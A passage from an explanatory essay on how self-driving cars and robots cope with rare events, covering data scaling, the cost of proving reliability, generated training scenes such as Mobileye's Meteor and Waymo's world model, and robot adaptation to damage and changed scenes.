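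The first type made up about one clip in 3,100, so to get the 1,926 extra clips by collecting at random, the company would have had to add about six million clips to the training set. Quadrupling all the data should, at an exponent of 0.188, lower the error by about 23%, nearly as much as the targeted clips did. Targeted data therefore doesn't seem to break the power law, but it lets engineers quadruple a few hundred clips instead of two million.

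This is good evidence for adding rare scenarios, but both results are open-loop errors, and the extra clips replaced others, which may have made the model slightly worse elsewhere. Somebody also has to find the clips. If they come from ordinary driving, the fleet has to drive past about 3,100 scenes for each one it keeps, so the wait remains even though training gets cheaper. A company can avoid the wait for scenes at a known place, such as a highway entrance, by sending a driver there all day, but it can't do that for unpredictable events, such as a mattress falling off a truck.

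Staging an event costs the same however rare the event is, so an opponent pays $200 for a set of cones whether cones like that appear by chance once a week or once a century. A maker who waits for the event pays more the rarer it is, at least in proportion to 1/p. The maker can close much of this gap by staging events too. If it takes 1,926 examples at $200 each, the data cost about $385,000, or 1,926 times G. The difference is still large, but it no longer grows as the event gets rarer.

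Zheng and colleagues also tested the model on two types of scenario they had removed from the training data. One was steering around an obstacle at highway speed. The model could still learn separately to drive fast and to steer around obstacles slowly. With 50,000 clips, the model did worse on the missing types than on similar familiar ones. With two million, the difference had shrunk, and the model did better on the highway obstacles than on the familiar scenarios. This contradicts the assumption that rare cases have nothing in common. However, the training data still covered the skills these scenarios combine, and a car that has never encountered a police roadblock may lack some of the skills needed to handle one.

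Changing the training task can also help a car learn more from the same data. Li, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveVLA-W0*, trained models on up to 70 million frames of driving. Some models learned only to copy the driver's path, while others also learned to predict the next camera images, which contain much more to learn from than the few numbers that describe a path. The benefit of image prediction varied a lot between types of model. For one type, going from 700,000 frames to 70 million reduced the path error by only 4% with copying alone, but by 34% with image prediction. For another type, the reductions were 22% and 21%. At 70 million frames, image prediction lowered collisions by 20% in the first type and 16% in the second.

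Trial and error in a simulator seems to help more than recordings of human driving, which don't include the model's own mistakes. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* that models that copied human drivers stopped improving much after about 20,000 scenes. Models that practised by reinforcement learning had far fewer collisions after training on at most 10,000 scenes.

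Jeon and colleagues also tested whether the networks' internal activity could be used to predict where other vehicles were about to go. More data made the models better at ignoring distant vehicles, but in near-collisions they often registered the dangerous vehicle too late. Removing other vehicles at random, which should make driving easier, made the models drive worse. They apparently depended on traffic that was irrelevant to their route, so even an unusually empty road could disrupt them.

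### Whether each nine takes the same work

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and each further nine means a tenth as many failures. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving AI from 2017 to 2022, described progress as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and said that "every single nine is the same amount of work."

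If the failure rate instead follows a power law, falling as the amount of data to the power −α, each nine takes 10^(1/α) times as much data as the one before. That is 100 times as much when α is 0.5, 100,000 times when it is 0.2 and ten billion times when it is 0.1. Adding three nines when α is 0.5 would take a million times the original data, whereas on Karpathy's account it takes three times the work of adding one.

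The two views can both be right, because work and data are different quantities. Karpathy's "work" includes improving the networks, the sensors and the ways of finding useful clips. With those improvements, and with computing getting cheaper every year, a team that stayed the same size could use far more data on its fifth nine than on its second.

They also correspond to different assumptions about the tail. Suppose each kind of failure is half as common as the one before it. Then removing 90% of the remaining failures always means fixing three or four more kinds, so each nine takes the same work. If frequencies instead fall as i^(−β) with β = 2, the number of kinds the company has fixed must grow tenfold for each nine. With β = 1.25, it must grow 10,000-fold. Constant work is then possible only if b, the number of kinds each fix covers, grows as fast as the total number of kinds fixed. Karpathy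 spoke of "pockets of behavior that need patching", which sounds more like b = 1.

Karpathy's evidence is a vague recollection that Tesla got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years, which would be 20 to 30 months per nine. It isn't clear whether the nines refer to trips, miles or something else. Still, a pure power law with a very low exponent fits the history of driverless cars even less well. Patel mentioned that human drivers make a mistake about every 400,000 miles. At an exponent of 0.1, getting from one mistake every ten miles to one every 400,000 would take 10^46 times as much data. Waymo, with some human help, crashes less often than once every 400,000 miles, so it must have improved in ways other than collecting more of the same driving.

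Even so, the march of nines isn't a reliable forecast. In the past, keeping the work per nine constant depended on finding fixes that covered many failures at once, and the easiest of those fixes tend to come first.

### The cost of proof

Suppose a company does achieve another nine. It also has to show that it has, and the cost of that certainly isn't constant.

If a car has an independent probability r of failing on each mile, its chance of driving n miles without failing is (1 − r)^n, or about e^(−rn) when r is small. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r, a company needs to drive enough miles without a failure that a car with a rate of r would have had at most a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/r. The same rule gives the limit of one in 2,300 for Waymo's 7,000 crossings at dark traffic lights.

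For a failure rate of one in 400,000 miles, this takes 1.2 million miles. Waymo was driving about two million miles a week in late 2025, so it could have done that in four or five days. For Koopman's yardstick of 100 million miles per critical mishap, it takes 300 million miles, or nearly three years at the same pace. A mishap rate ten times lower takes three billion miles, which would be 29 years of driving at that pace, or almost six with a fleet five times as large.

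These figures assume that the car has no failures during the test, but a car that is barely good enough to pass will usually have at least one. A car whose true failure rate is half of r has only a 22% chance of driving 3/r miles without a failure. If its rate is a tenth of r, the chance is 74%. If there is one failure, the company needs about 4.7/r miles in total instead of 3/r.

A better learning method can't reduce these numbers for anyone who tests by ordinary driving, because they depend only on how much evidence it takes to rule out bad luck. The rule also assumes that the car and the roads stay the same. Waymo traced its school bus fault to a software release, so the miles driven before that release were no evidence about the fault. Strictly speaking, the count should start again with every update, which no company could manage. Companies instead have to argue that most updates change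 little, which is sometimes false.

Testing can take much less time when a company knows which events to test. Suppose an event happens once in a million miles, and the company wants to show that its cars mishandle it less than once in 100 times. That takes about 300 encounters, or 300 million miles of ordinary driving. Staged tests would supply them in five hours at 60 runs an hour, the rate in the invented parking-lot example. The staged encounters would vary less than real ones, and the company would have to repeat the exercise for every event on its list. For events that nobody has listed, driving on real roads is still the only source of direct evidence.

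## Generating rare events to train on

If an opponent can stage a closed lane for $200, the company that makes the car can do the same first. The company can also save money by simulating the closure, whereas the opponent has to put cones on a real street. Staging the 1,926 examples would cost about $385,000, while simulating them would cost $1,926 at an invented price of $1 per clip.

Generating rare events is attractive because real recordings of them are scarce. *WOD-E2E* (2025), Waymo's public collection of such recordings, has 4,021 clips totaling about 12 hours. The scenarios occur with a frequency below 0.03%. If that is a share of driving time, a fleet would need to drive for at least 40,000 hours to record as much.

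Cheap clips lower only part of A, though, because the company still has to find out what its cars do badly, retrain them and check the result. If that work takes $1.6 million of engineers' time, as in the guess about Waymo's school bus repair, saving $383,000 on examples lowers A by about 19%. Cheap generation helps the defender much more if a machine can also find the failures and check the retrained cars.

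### How Meteor finds a weakness

Mobileye built Meteor, an AI agent that reasons about images and text, to do this work. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) present it in *Driving The Long Tail* as a remedy for the noise that they think makes rare cases so slow to learn. Meteor searches millions of hours of recorded driving. A model has described each clip in about 120 words and scored it on properties such as rarity and visibility, so Meteor can search for, say, unusual scenes at night.

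Their main example is a system that overlooks partly hidden pedestrians. Meteor deals with it in four steps:

1. It examines the system's failures on the training data and proposes a cause. Here, the system seems to expect a head, a torso and legs, and gives too little weight to a person when something hides one of them.
2. It writes searches that should find more cases, including "torso visible, no legs", "feet hidden by car hood" and "draped clothing person".
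3. It picks the most informative results and runs the system on them. If the system does significantly worse on these than on average, Meteor accepts the explanation. Otherwise the original failure may have been one odd frame.
4. It adds the examples to the system's training.

When there are too few recordings of a rare event, developers can use a generator to make more. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a simulator called Genario that recreates a failure and then varies the weather, the light, the road layout and the position of obstacles.

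Meteor's explanation matters for b because it applies to people in bulky clothing and people cut off by the edge of the image, as well as people standing behind cars, so one round of training might cover all three. An engineer who saw only the first failure might have collected more pictures of people standing behind cars. Mobileye could test the explanation by leaving bulky clothing out of the new examples and checking whether the system still improved on people wearing it.

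### The worst named scenario

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all recorded scenes. Meteor's objective is different:

min over θ of max over s in S of E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from V(s)

Here θ is the system's weights, S is the set of scenarios Meteor can specify, V(s) is a set of variations on scenario s, and ℓ is the loss on one example. Meteor searches for the scenario with the highest average loss across its variations, and training then updates the weights to reduce that loss.

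Suppose a car fails in ten of every million scenes. One failure involves a motorcyclist lying in the road, a scenario that occurs once in a million scenes and that the car always gets wrong. The other nine are scattered among ordinary scenes. Removing a third of the scattered failures prevents three failures per million scenes, while fixing the motorcyclist scenario prevents only one, so a method that minimises the average failure rate gives more weight to the scattered failures. Meteor's objective gives more weight to the motorcyclist scenario, because the car fails there 100% of the time, compared with about 0.001% elsewhere.

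Averaging over variations protects the method from bad labels. Boosting, an older technique, concentrates on the individual examples with the worst results, so a single mislabelled clip can skew the training. With averaging, if that clip has a loss of 10 and 199 similar clips have a loss of 0.1, the scenario's average is only about 0.15. A real weakness with a loss of 3 on every variation has an average 20 times as high.

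Meteor could name its scenarios too broadly or too narrowly. If the scenario is "pedestrian", averaging over all pedestrians would mask high losses on the hidden ones. A scenario as narrow as "pedestrian behind a red van in the rain at dusk" may have so few clips that one bad label matters again. A strict search for the worst scenario could also keep returning to one that no driver could handle, such as a child stepping out two metres in front of a fast car, because training can't remove the loss there.

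### Results from Mobileye and others

Mobileye's two posts about Meteor describe a sensible process and show examples of its output, but neither reports an error rate before and after training, the number of weaknesses Meteor has found, or the cost of fixing one. We therefore can't estimate A or b from them.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that the long tail is huge but "enumerable" with the right tools. Earlier slides from Mobileye describe a pessimistic case in which there are too many rare events for any one to matter noticeably. Both could be true, since a company might be able to list every rare event and still have too many to handle. Mobileye also says that Meteor doesn't target "black swan" events, meaning combinations of rare conditions that essentially never repeat. Many of the 100,000 kinds of surprise in Koopman's pessimistic example would probably fit that description, because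 each occurs once in 100 billion miles.

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) provides better evidence for targeted generation. For each of two driving models, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, the researchers trained a simplified copy of the part that plans the car's path. They used the copy to search for situations that would make the model crash the car, which takes much less computation than producing video for every attempt. They then turned 50 of these situations per model into video and trained the model on them.

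Training on 50 scenes cut SparseDrive's collision rate in a simulated test of dangerous situations from 28.0% to 12.2% and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%, with little harm to normal driving. Each scene came with a safe escape path, which served as the right answer in training and kept impossible situations out of the set.

### Waymo's world model

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts or generates what happens next in an environment. In February, Waymo (2026) announced one built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Users can move around in the scenes Genie 3 generates, which run at 24 frames a second and stay consistent for minutes, according to NeurIPS's *Genie 3*.

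Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, so it can generate things that Waymo's fleet has never recorded. Waymo trained it further to produce laser-scanner data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the car's actions and the layout of the road and traffic, and they can use a written description to control the whole scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

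Waymo gave no figures on whether training with these scenes makes its cars drive better. Its recall over flooded roads that same spring is weak evidence against the method, because Waymo hasn't said whether it had trained the cars on generated floods, and a flooded cul-de-sac isn't much like water across a fast road.

Researchers, most of them at Waymo, had tested an earlier and much smaller generator in *Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They trained one copy of a driving model on real video for 40,000 steps. They trained another on a million generated videos for the first 20,000 steps and on real video for the rest. On real test scenes, the second copy's average path error over five seconds was 1.8% lower (0.7333 against 0.7469). It was 3.1% lower at night and 1.2% lower in rain.

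These gains are small and come from open-loop tests. The generated videos also copied the traffic and road layout of real recordings, so the experiment shows that generated video can be useful for training, but it doesn't show whether invented events would be.

*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing rare events. It took clips of roadworks, cyclists and unusual vehicles filmed from the front of a car, and generated the missing side and rear views. A driving model trained on these scored 0.748 in closed-loop simulation, against 0.764 for one trained on real footage from all the cameras, and neither crashed. However, there were probably only about 18 test scenes, judging by the percentages in the results, and training on 10,000 randomly chosen examples had already cut the collision rate from 59% to 11%. The method also requires at least one real clip of the event.

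Generated data may be most useful for the drifting problem. In *SimScale*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) altered the car's path in real recordings, rendered what its cameras would have seen, and generated a suitable response. Adding this data to real data improved all three types of driving model they tried, and the gains grew predictably with the amount of simulated data.

### Fitting the environment to the agent

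Most randomly generated scenes are wasted on a system that is already good. If a robot copes with 99 of every 100 generated rooms, only one shows it anything new. *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the robot's own behaviour to decide what to generate.

Their example is a simulated robot that has to find the fridge in an apartment. A language model looks at a map of the robot's route and lists any problems, such as passing too close to furniture, even if the robot reached the fridge. The language model then moves or rotates one object at a time to make those problems harder to avoid, for example by narrowing a passage. If a move would push a chair through a bed, the program stops the chair at the last free position. The robot would then train in the new apartment, and the cycle would repeat.

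Yeo and colleagues have demonstrated the generator but haven't yet trained a robot on its output. They report that language models sometimes wrongly predict where furniture will end up, so they give the model a picture of the result so it can correct mistakes.

The proposal also gives the generator two goals that may conflict. The generator should produce whatever most improves the robot in apartments the robot hasn't seen, but at each step it looks for the solvable apartment in which the robot does worst. That apartment may not be the most useful one for training, since a beginner usually learns little from the hardest problem available.

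### The robot hand and the accelerated tests

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a simpler version of this idea. OpenAI trained a neural network entirely in simulation to control a real five-fingered hand. The simulation started with a single environment, matched to measurements of the real robot. The program then set one property, such as friction or the size of the cube, to the edge of its current range and tested the network there. It widened the range if the network did well and narrowed it if the network did badly. By the end, gravity varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared (it is about 9.8 on Earth).

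The training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months. The best network completed a sequence of 15 face rotations in six of ten trials on the real hand, and a sequence of 26, enough for the hardest scrambles, in two. Akkaya and colleagues also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand and the cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The network hadn't trained on any of these, but it could still turn the cube several times. They didn't measure how much worse it performed.

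One adaptation therefore covered several kinds of disruption, but it was expensive. OpenAI used 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. At an invented price of one cent per core per hour, running them for three months would cost about $640,000, compared with a few dollars for a rubber glove. That is about $160,000 for each of the four kinds of disruption (the glove, the tied fingers, the blanket and the poking). The true b is probably much larger than four, because nobody counted the other disruptions that the hand could have handled.

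Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, generated dangerous situations to test self-driving cars. They trained the simulated vehicles around a car to drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous move at well-chosen moments. The vehicles could learn when to make these moves using only the time steps in which a crash was possible, so in one experiment the researchers could discard 99.3% of the steps.

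Staging so many dangerous moves would make the car look far less safe than it is, so the method gives each crash less weight. If a move happens once in 100,000 opportunities on real roads and once in 10 in the test, a crash that follows it counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. On average, the weighted crash rate matches the rate in ordinary simulated traffic.

In a two-lane highway simulation, the researchers needed about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. They also drove a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks and reached the same precision after 156 tests on one and 117 on the other. They estimate that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each.

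This makes safety much easier to prove for the dangers included. Feng and colleagues left training on their dangerous scenes to future work.

### Events that the generator leaves out

Mathematically, the estimate from these tests is reliable only if the generated traffic has some chance of producing every crash that could really happen. If the simulator can't produce an event, the estimate leaves out crashes involving it, and running more tests won't reveal the mistake. Feng and colleagues included the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not weather or roadworks.

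Waymo's model can represent far more than that, but some of Waymo's worst problems came from its human helpers. They fell behind during the San Francisco blackout, and they gave a car the wrong answer about a school bus. A street simulator would not have reproduced either problem unless someone had added the helpers and their workload.

Even if a generator can produce a rare scene, it may get the consequences wrong. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that the futures some world models predict may be poorly calibrated in rare scenes. The models have the least data for those scenes.

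The overall size of this limit is unclear. A company could measure it by saving a copy of its generator today and checking, a year later, how many of that year's failures the saved copy could have generated.

### Wrong physics

The evidence that simulated worlds can mislead is much stronger. In a simpler task, OpenAI's hand had to turn a block to as many as 50 positions in a row, and a company choosing between two networks by their simulation results would have picked the worse one. The network trained with ranges that engineers had set by hand averaged 42.5 positions in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. The other, trained for the same time with automatically widened ranges, averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand.

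Varying the simulation helped even more with vision. A network trained without random changes to lighting, colours and camera positions misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. Training with those changes made the errors about 7 degrees in simulation and 8 on real images. Much of this gap can therefore be reduced, and the simulator doesn't need to match reality exactly if reality falls within the range of its variations.

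Driving simulators have a similar problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested whether their driving model planned differently when shown real videos and generated copies of the same scenes. Its plans were alike in 69.6% of scenes, while perfect copies would have scored about 95%. The generator therefore changed the model's plan in roughly a quarter of scenes. This test doesn't check whether water, ice or a skidding truck would behave realistically.

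Many reported gains also come from tests inside a simulator. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a driving model that had fewer collisions after practising in a world model, but the test scenes were simulated too. If the simulated brakes work too well on wet roads, a model can learn to brake late and still pass the test.

### An opponent who searches elsewhere

Meteor searches for the worst scenario in S, the set of scenarios it can specify. An opponent can use anything that works on a real street, including scenarios outside S, so the worst case available to the opponent is at least as bad as the worst one Meteor can find.

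The 50-scene experiment suggests that a driving model benefits more from scenes made to defeat that particular model. Training DiffusionDrive on such scenes cut its collision rate by 18.3 percentage points. Scenes made to defeat SparseDrive also contained dangerous traffic, but training DiffusionDrive on them cut its collision rate by only 6.7 points, about 63% less. A company may therefore need new scenes whenever it changes its driving model substantially, which would make generation a recurring cost.

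Even with the right scenes, SparseDrive still crashed in 12.2% of the tests and DiffusionDrive in 19.2%. Better physics alone won't solve this problem. KataGo's developers had a perfect simulator, since the rules of Go fully define the game, and new attackers still found ways to beat KataGo after it trained on ring positions.

The company has the advantage of being able to search its own software in private, at a dollar or less per attempt. But someone who finds a good trick outside S can still repeat it until the company responds. To estimate how often people would find such tricks, the company could pay outsiders to disrupt its cars on a closed track, without telling them which scenes it had generated, and count how many of their successful tricks were already in S.

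## Robots that meet damage and changed scenes

OpenAI's robot hand could still turn a cube after researchers tied some of its fingers together, although it had never trained with them tied. Walking robots have since recovered from much worse. One lost its lower legs and was walking on its knees about eight seconds later. But a robot arm that succeeds at 94% of its tasks may succeed at only 16% after someone moves the camera.

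### Searching a map of gaits

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a way for a six-legged robot to recover from damage without identifying what has broken. Engineers used to prepare robots for damage by having them diagnose the fault and then follow a plan written for it, which fails if the diagnosis is wrong or nobody has written the plan.

The robot's gait depends on 36 numbers, which control how far each joint swings and when. That is too many to search by trial and error on a broken robot, so the researchers did most of the searching in simulation. They sorted gaits by the share of time each of the six legs spends on the ground, using five values from 0 to 100%, which gives 15,625 (5^6) types of gait. A program repeatedly took an existing gait, changed it at random, measured its simulated speed and kept it if it was the fastest of its type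 so far. After 40 million attempts, which took about two weeks on one computer, it had a map of about 13,000 gaits.

When the robot loses a leg, it tries the gait with the best prediction, measures its real speed and corrects the map:

predicted speed of gait x = simulated speed of x + sum over tested gaits i of w_i(x) × (measured speed of i − simulated speed of i)

The weight w_i(x) is large when gait i resembles gait x and close to zero when it doesn't. If a gait that relies on the missing leg reaches 0.05 metres per second instead of a simulated 0.30, the predictions for similar gaits also fall, and the robot tries a quite different gait. It stops testing gaits when one's measured speed is more than 90% of the best speed still predicted anywhere on the map.

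In separate tests, the researchers shortened one leg, cut the power to one, removed one, and removed two. Each kind of damage slowed a standard gait from 0.24 metres per second to about 0.04. The robot typically found a replacement gait in eight trials and 66 seconds, and the replacements had median speeds between 0.17 and 0.24 metres per second. A robot arm with eight joints recovered in under two minutes from 14 combinations of stuck and misaligned joints. Without the map, the same kind of search over the original 36 numbers found no gait that worked.

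### Estimating hidden conditions from recent movement

A robot that is about to fall over cannot take a minute to adapt. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, cut the time to less than a second with a method called Rapid Motor Adaptation. The method estimates conditions the robot cannot observe directly, such as slippery ground or a heavy load, from how the robot has just moved.

Training has two stages, both in simulation. In the first, a controller learns to walk by trial and error while the simulator supplies 17 physical variables: the mass and position of the load (three numbers), the strength of each of the 12 motors, ground friction and ground height. A small network compresses these into eight numbers, which the controller uses to choose its next movement.

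A real robot has no simulator to supply the friction value, so in the second stage another network learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of commands and movements. This works because the same command moves the robot differently on ice than on concrete.

The first stage took 24 hours on an ordinary desktop computer and covered 1.2 billion time steps, or about 139 days of walking at 100 time steps a second. The second stage took another three hours.

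A real four-legged robot then walked on sand and mud without failing or needing further training. It got down the steps of a hiking trail in 70% of trials, though its simulator had contained no stairs. It crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of trials. It also carried 12 kilograms, equal to its own weight, after training with loads of up to 6 kilograms.

In simulated tests, the controller succeeded 52.1% of the time without the estimates, 73.5% with them, and 76.2% when the simulator supplied the true values. Estimating the conditions from half a second of movement therefore gave the controller about 89% of the benefit of knowing them exactly. Because the estimates still contain errors, *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) adds a further stage of training for a two-legged robot, in which the controller practises with the estimates instead of the true values.

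### One controller for many bodies

Kumar and colleagues varied the strength of the simulated motors by only 10% in either direction, so training did not prepare their robot for a dead motor or a missing leg. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one controller on about 100,000 simulated robots that had two or four legs, with or without wheels, and randomly varied proportions, masses and joint limits. The controller receives no description of the body it is moving.

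All three researchers work at the robotics company Skild AI. The company explains that a controller trained on one robot can memorise a way of walking that suits that body, whereas one trained on many bodies has to find a strategy that works for all of them.

LocoFormer also has a memory of up to about 18 seconds, compared with half a second in the earlier method, and this memory carries over from a fall to the next attempt. Its training rewards the total result over several attempts, so an early fall can be worthwhile if it reveals something about the body.

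Liu and colleagues tested it on real robots under conditions that the training had not included. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forward, shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs after two or three seconds. With its lower legs cut off, the robot stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before it switched to large swings from the thigh, though a caption in the same paper gives the time as tens of seconds. A robot balancing on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third.

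Liu and colleagues don't report how often each recovery succeeded on the real robots, but they tested LocoFormer more systematically in simulation. On ten existing robot designs that were not in the training set, it scored 0.96 out of 1 for progress towards a goal, and 0.98 if it had five seconds to adapt beforehand. Controllers trained for each robot individually scored 0.99. A controller that received a description of the robot's body but had a short memory scored 0.78, so the longer memory seems to matter more than knowing the body's shape.

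### Robot arms in changed scenes

Many of the newest robot arms run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten such models, some variants of one another, on simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. They changed one thing at a time: the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of the objects.

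Moving the camera and changing the starting pose lowered success rates the most. The success rate of π0, a widely used model, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera was moved and to 6.6% with a new starting pose. New lighting or a new background lowered it only to about 79%. Some of the camera changes were large, with the camera twice as far away or as much as 75 degrees around the scene. A person controlling the arm by video would still have coped with most of the camera changes.

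The models seem to have memorised where things were. Extra clutter on the table hardly affected five of them, but moving the target object lowered their success rates a lot. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well on one group of tasks without any instruction. When the researchers changed an instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, models still tended to go for the soup.

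Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and found that it consistently did worse than expected from the effect of each change alone. If two changes acted independently, a model that kept 80% of its successes under each would keep 64% under both. Seven kinds of change can combine in 120 ways, so fixing each kind separately could leave many combinations uncovered.

### Training on more varied scenes

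Fei and colleagues then generated more than 20,000 successful examples in varied scenes and trained OpenVLA-OFT on them. The table shows the effect, along with results from *ΔWAM* (2026) for two newer models, π0.5 (the successor to π0) and ΔWAM. ΔWAM is a world-action model, which the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines as a model that adapts a video generator and learns to predict future observations as well as actions.

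| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT after varied training | π0.5 | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | not reported | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Camera position | 55.6% | 92.8% | 75.4% | 60.9% |
| Starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | 77.5% | 96.2% |
| Instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% | 85.6% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | 96.9% | 86.8% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | 94.6% | 94.1% |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | 89.7% | 96.4% |
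| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | 85.7% | 58.4% |
| All changed tasks | 67.9% | 79.5% | 85.7% | 87.8% |

One round of varied training helped with all seven kinds of change. It nearly solved the camera problem but did little for the starting pose. The same automated process produced the training and test scenes, so the gains are evidence that training can prepare robots for changes it covers, but not that it helps them cope with changes nobody anticipated.

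The experiment can't show how quickly success grows with the number of environments or objects, because it compares only two training sets, and the larger one has both more examples and more variety. Plotting a curve like the ones for driving would require several training sets that vary the number of environments and the number of objects separately.

ΔWAM succeeded 96.2% of the time from unfamiliar starting poses, although its only demonstrations of these tasks were the standard ones. Its developers had first trained its video network on 100 hours of other robot footage, which may have helped. During training, a separate world model predicts how the coming images would change if the arm moved slightly differently. Training then puts extra weight on predicting the parts of the images that would change, rather than the table and walls, which stay the same whatever the arm does. The weakness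 to starting poses looks reducible, because a different training method removed most of it without extra demonstrations of the tasks.

However, the model's overall lead is doubtful. The unweighted average of its seven results is 83.4%, compared with 86.5% for π0.5, and it is unclear how weighting by the number of tasks could reverse that order. *ΔWAM* also lists a rerun of π0 that scored 69.4% overall instead of 53.6%, so details of training or testing can matter as much as the choice of model.

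Results on one set of tasks don't reliably carry over to another either. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which applies the same seven changes to robots with two arms, π0.5 succeeded 27.6% of the time from new starting poses, compared with 77.5% in the table. ΔWAM scored 91.3% with new layouts, where it had been weak, but 19.1% with the camera moved.

Results on real arms were also mixed. In a task that involved moving ingredients, π0.5's progress score fell from 0.73 under normal light to 0.10 under a green light. ΔWAM's score barely changed, going from 0.63 to 0.60, but its score for wiping a board fell from 0.80 to 0.33 under the same green light. Each score is an average of only three trials, but a coloured lamp costs very little.

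### Whether arms learn from experience in use

ΔWAM chooses its movements from the latest camera image, the arm's current position and the instruction. It keeps no record of earlier attempts, so if the arm misses a bowl three times in a row, nothing in the model's input shows that the arm's aim is off. The walking robots can adapt because they use this kind of recent experience.

According to NVIDIA, whose technology Skild AI uses, Skild's newer model, S1, can learn while in use: after a single video demonstration, it can carry out a long task it has never encountered, without any change to its weights. If this works reliably, adapting to a new product on a production line could require little more than filming someone handle it. But a person still has to notice that the task has changed and show the right way to do it, so this is closer to getting human help efficiently than to a robot learning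 from its own falls.

A world model can also help an arm choose between actions. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a vision-language-action model proposed eight actions, and a world model predicted their results and picked the best. This raised success from 65% to 77% on the main tasks and from 25% to 49% on variants with familiar types of object. With new objects or new motions, success stayed near zero because none of the proposed actions were good.

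### Recovering by imagining the expected scene

Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming the Unseen*, use a world model in a stranger way. When someone moves an object in the middle of a task, their robot arm recovers by imagining that the object is still where it was. The method has five steps:

1. The world model predicts the next observation in compressed form, O_pred. The program compares it with the real one, O_real, by calculating D = ‖O_real − O_pred‖². If D exceeds a set threshold, something unexpected has happened.
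2. A separate tracking program finds the object and measures how far it has moved.
3. The arm shifts by the same distance, so its hand is in the expected position relative to the object.
4. The arm stops using its camera and acts on the world model's predictions, as though nothing had moved.
5. When this part of the task is done, the arm shifts back. It starts using the camera again if D has fallen below the threshold.

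Hu and colleagues tested a real arm on pressing a button, pouring tea and stacking blocks, and moved the objects well outside the training area while it worked. The arm succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts. An arm with the same tracking but no imagination succeeded in one of 30. In ten simulated tasks, the success rates were 73.8% with imagination and 23.9% without it.

The simulated result is weaker evidence of recovery than it looks, because Hu and colleagues bypassed the detector in those tests. Their script moved the object at a set moment and shifted the arm by exactly the same distance. In tasks that required it, the script also shifted the arm back at another set moment. These tests therefore measure how well the arm continues from imagined observations after the script has corrected its position. The real tests are more convincing because the robot had to detect the change and rely on a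 real tracker, but they covered only three tasks.

In another test, nobody moved anything, and after its first observations the real arm worked only from an imagined scene. It succeeded 76.7% of the time, so an arm can evidently do these tasks almost blind if its hand starts in the right place relative to the object. That is enough to handle a teapot that has moved 20 centimetres, but probably not one with a different handle, because the imagined scene would still contain the old teapot. The method also works less well when the gripper slips or when several unexpected things happen in a row.

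*Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) describes a more cautious planner. It penalizes any movement whose predicted result looks unlike the training data, because the world model's predictions are unreliable there. In simulation, this cut the average error in arranging a rope from 1.39 to 1.01 and in arranging a cloth from 9.23 to 5.37, though with only five test scenes for each. The penalty keeps a robot out of unfamiliar situations when it has a choice, but is less useful once a disruption has put the robot in one.

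### Why walking is easier to adapt

Kumar and colleagues needed only 17 numbers to describe the conditions for walking. Their robot had no camera, so the simulator didn't have to produce images, and the controller was a small network with layers of 128 units. As a result, a desktop computer could simulate 139 days of walking in one day.

A scene on a kitchen table is much harder to describe because it includes the shape, weight, stiffness and appearance of every object, and the forces wherever a finger, a cup and the table touch. The networks are also far larger. ΔWAM's video network has about five billion weights, and the model takes 0.43 seconds to choose a short series of movements. Making 1.2 billion such choices one after another would take about 16 years. Running many copies at once would take less time but would mean paying for more computers.

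Walking also gives a legged robot feedback many times a second on how its body responds to commands, while a robot arm may not detect an error in handling a cup until the cup slips.

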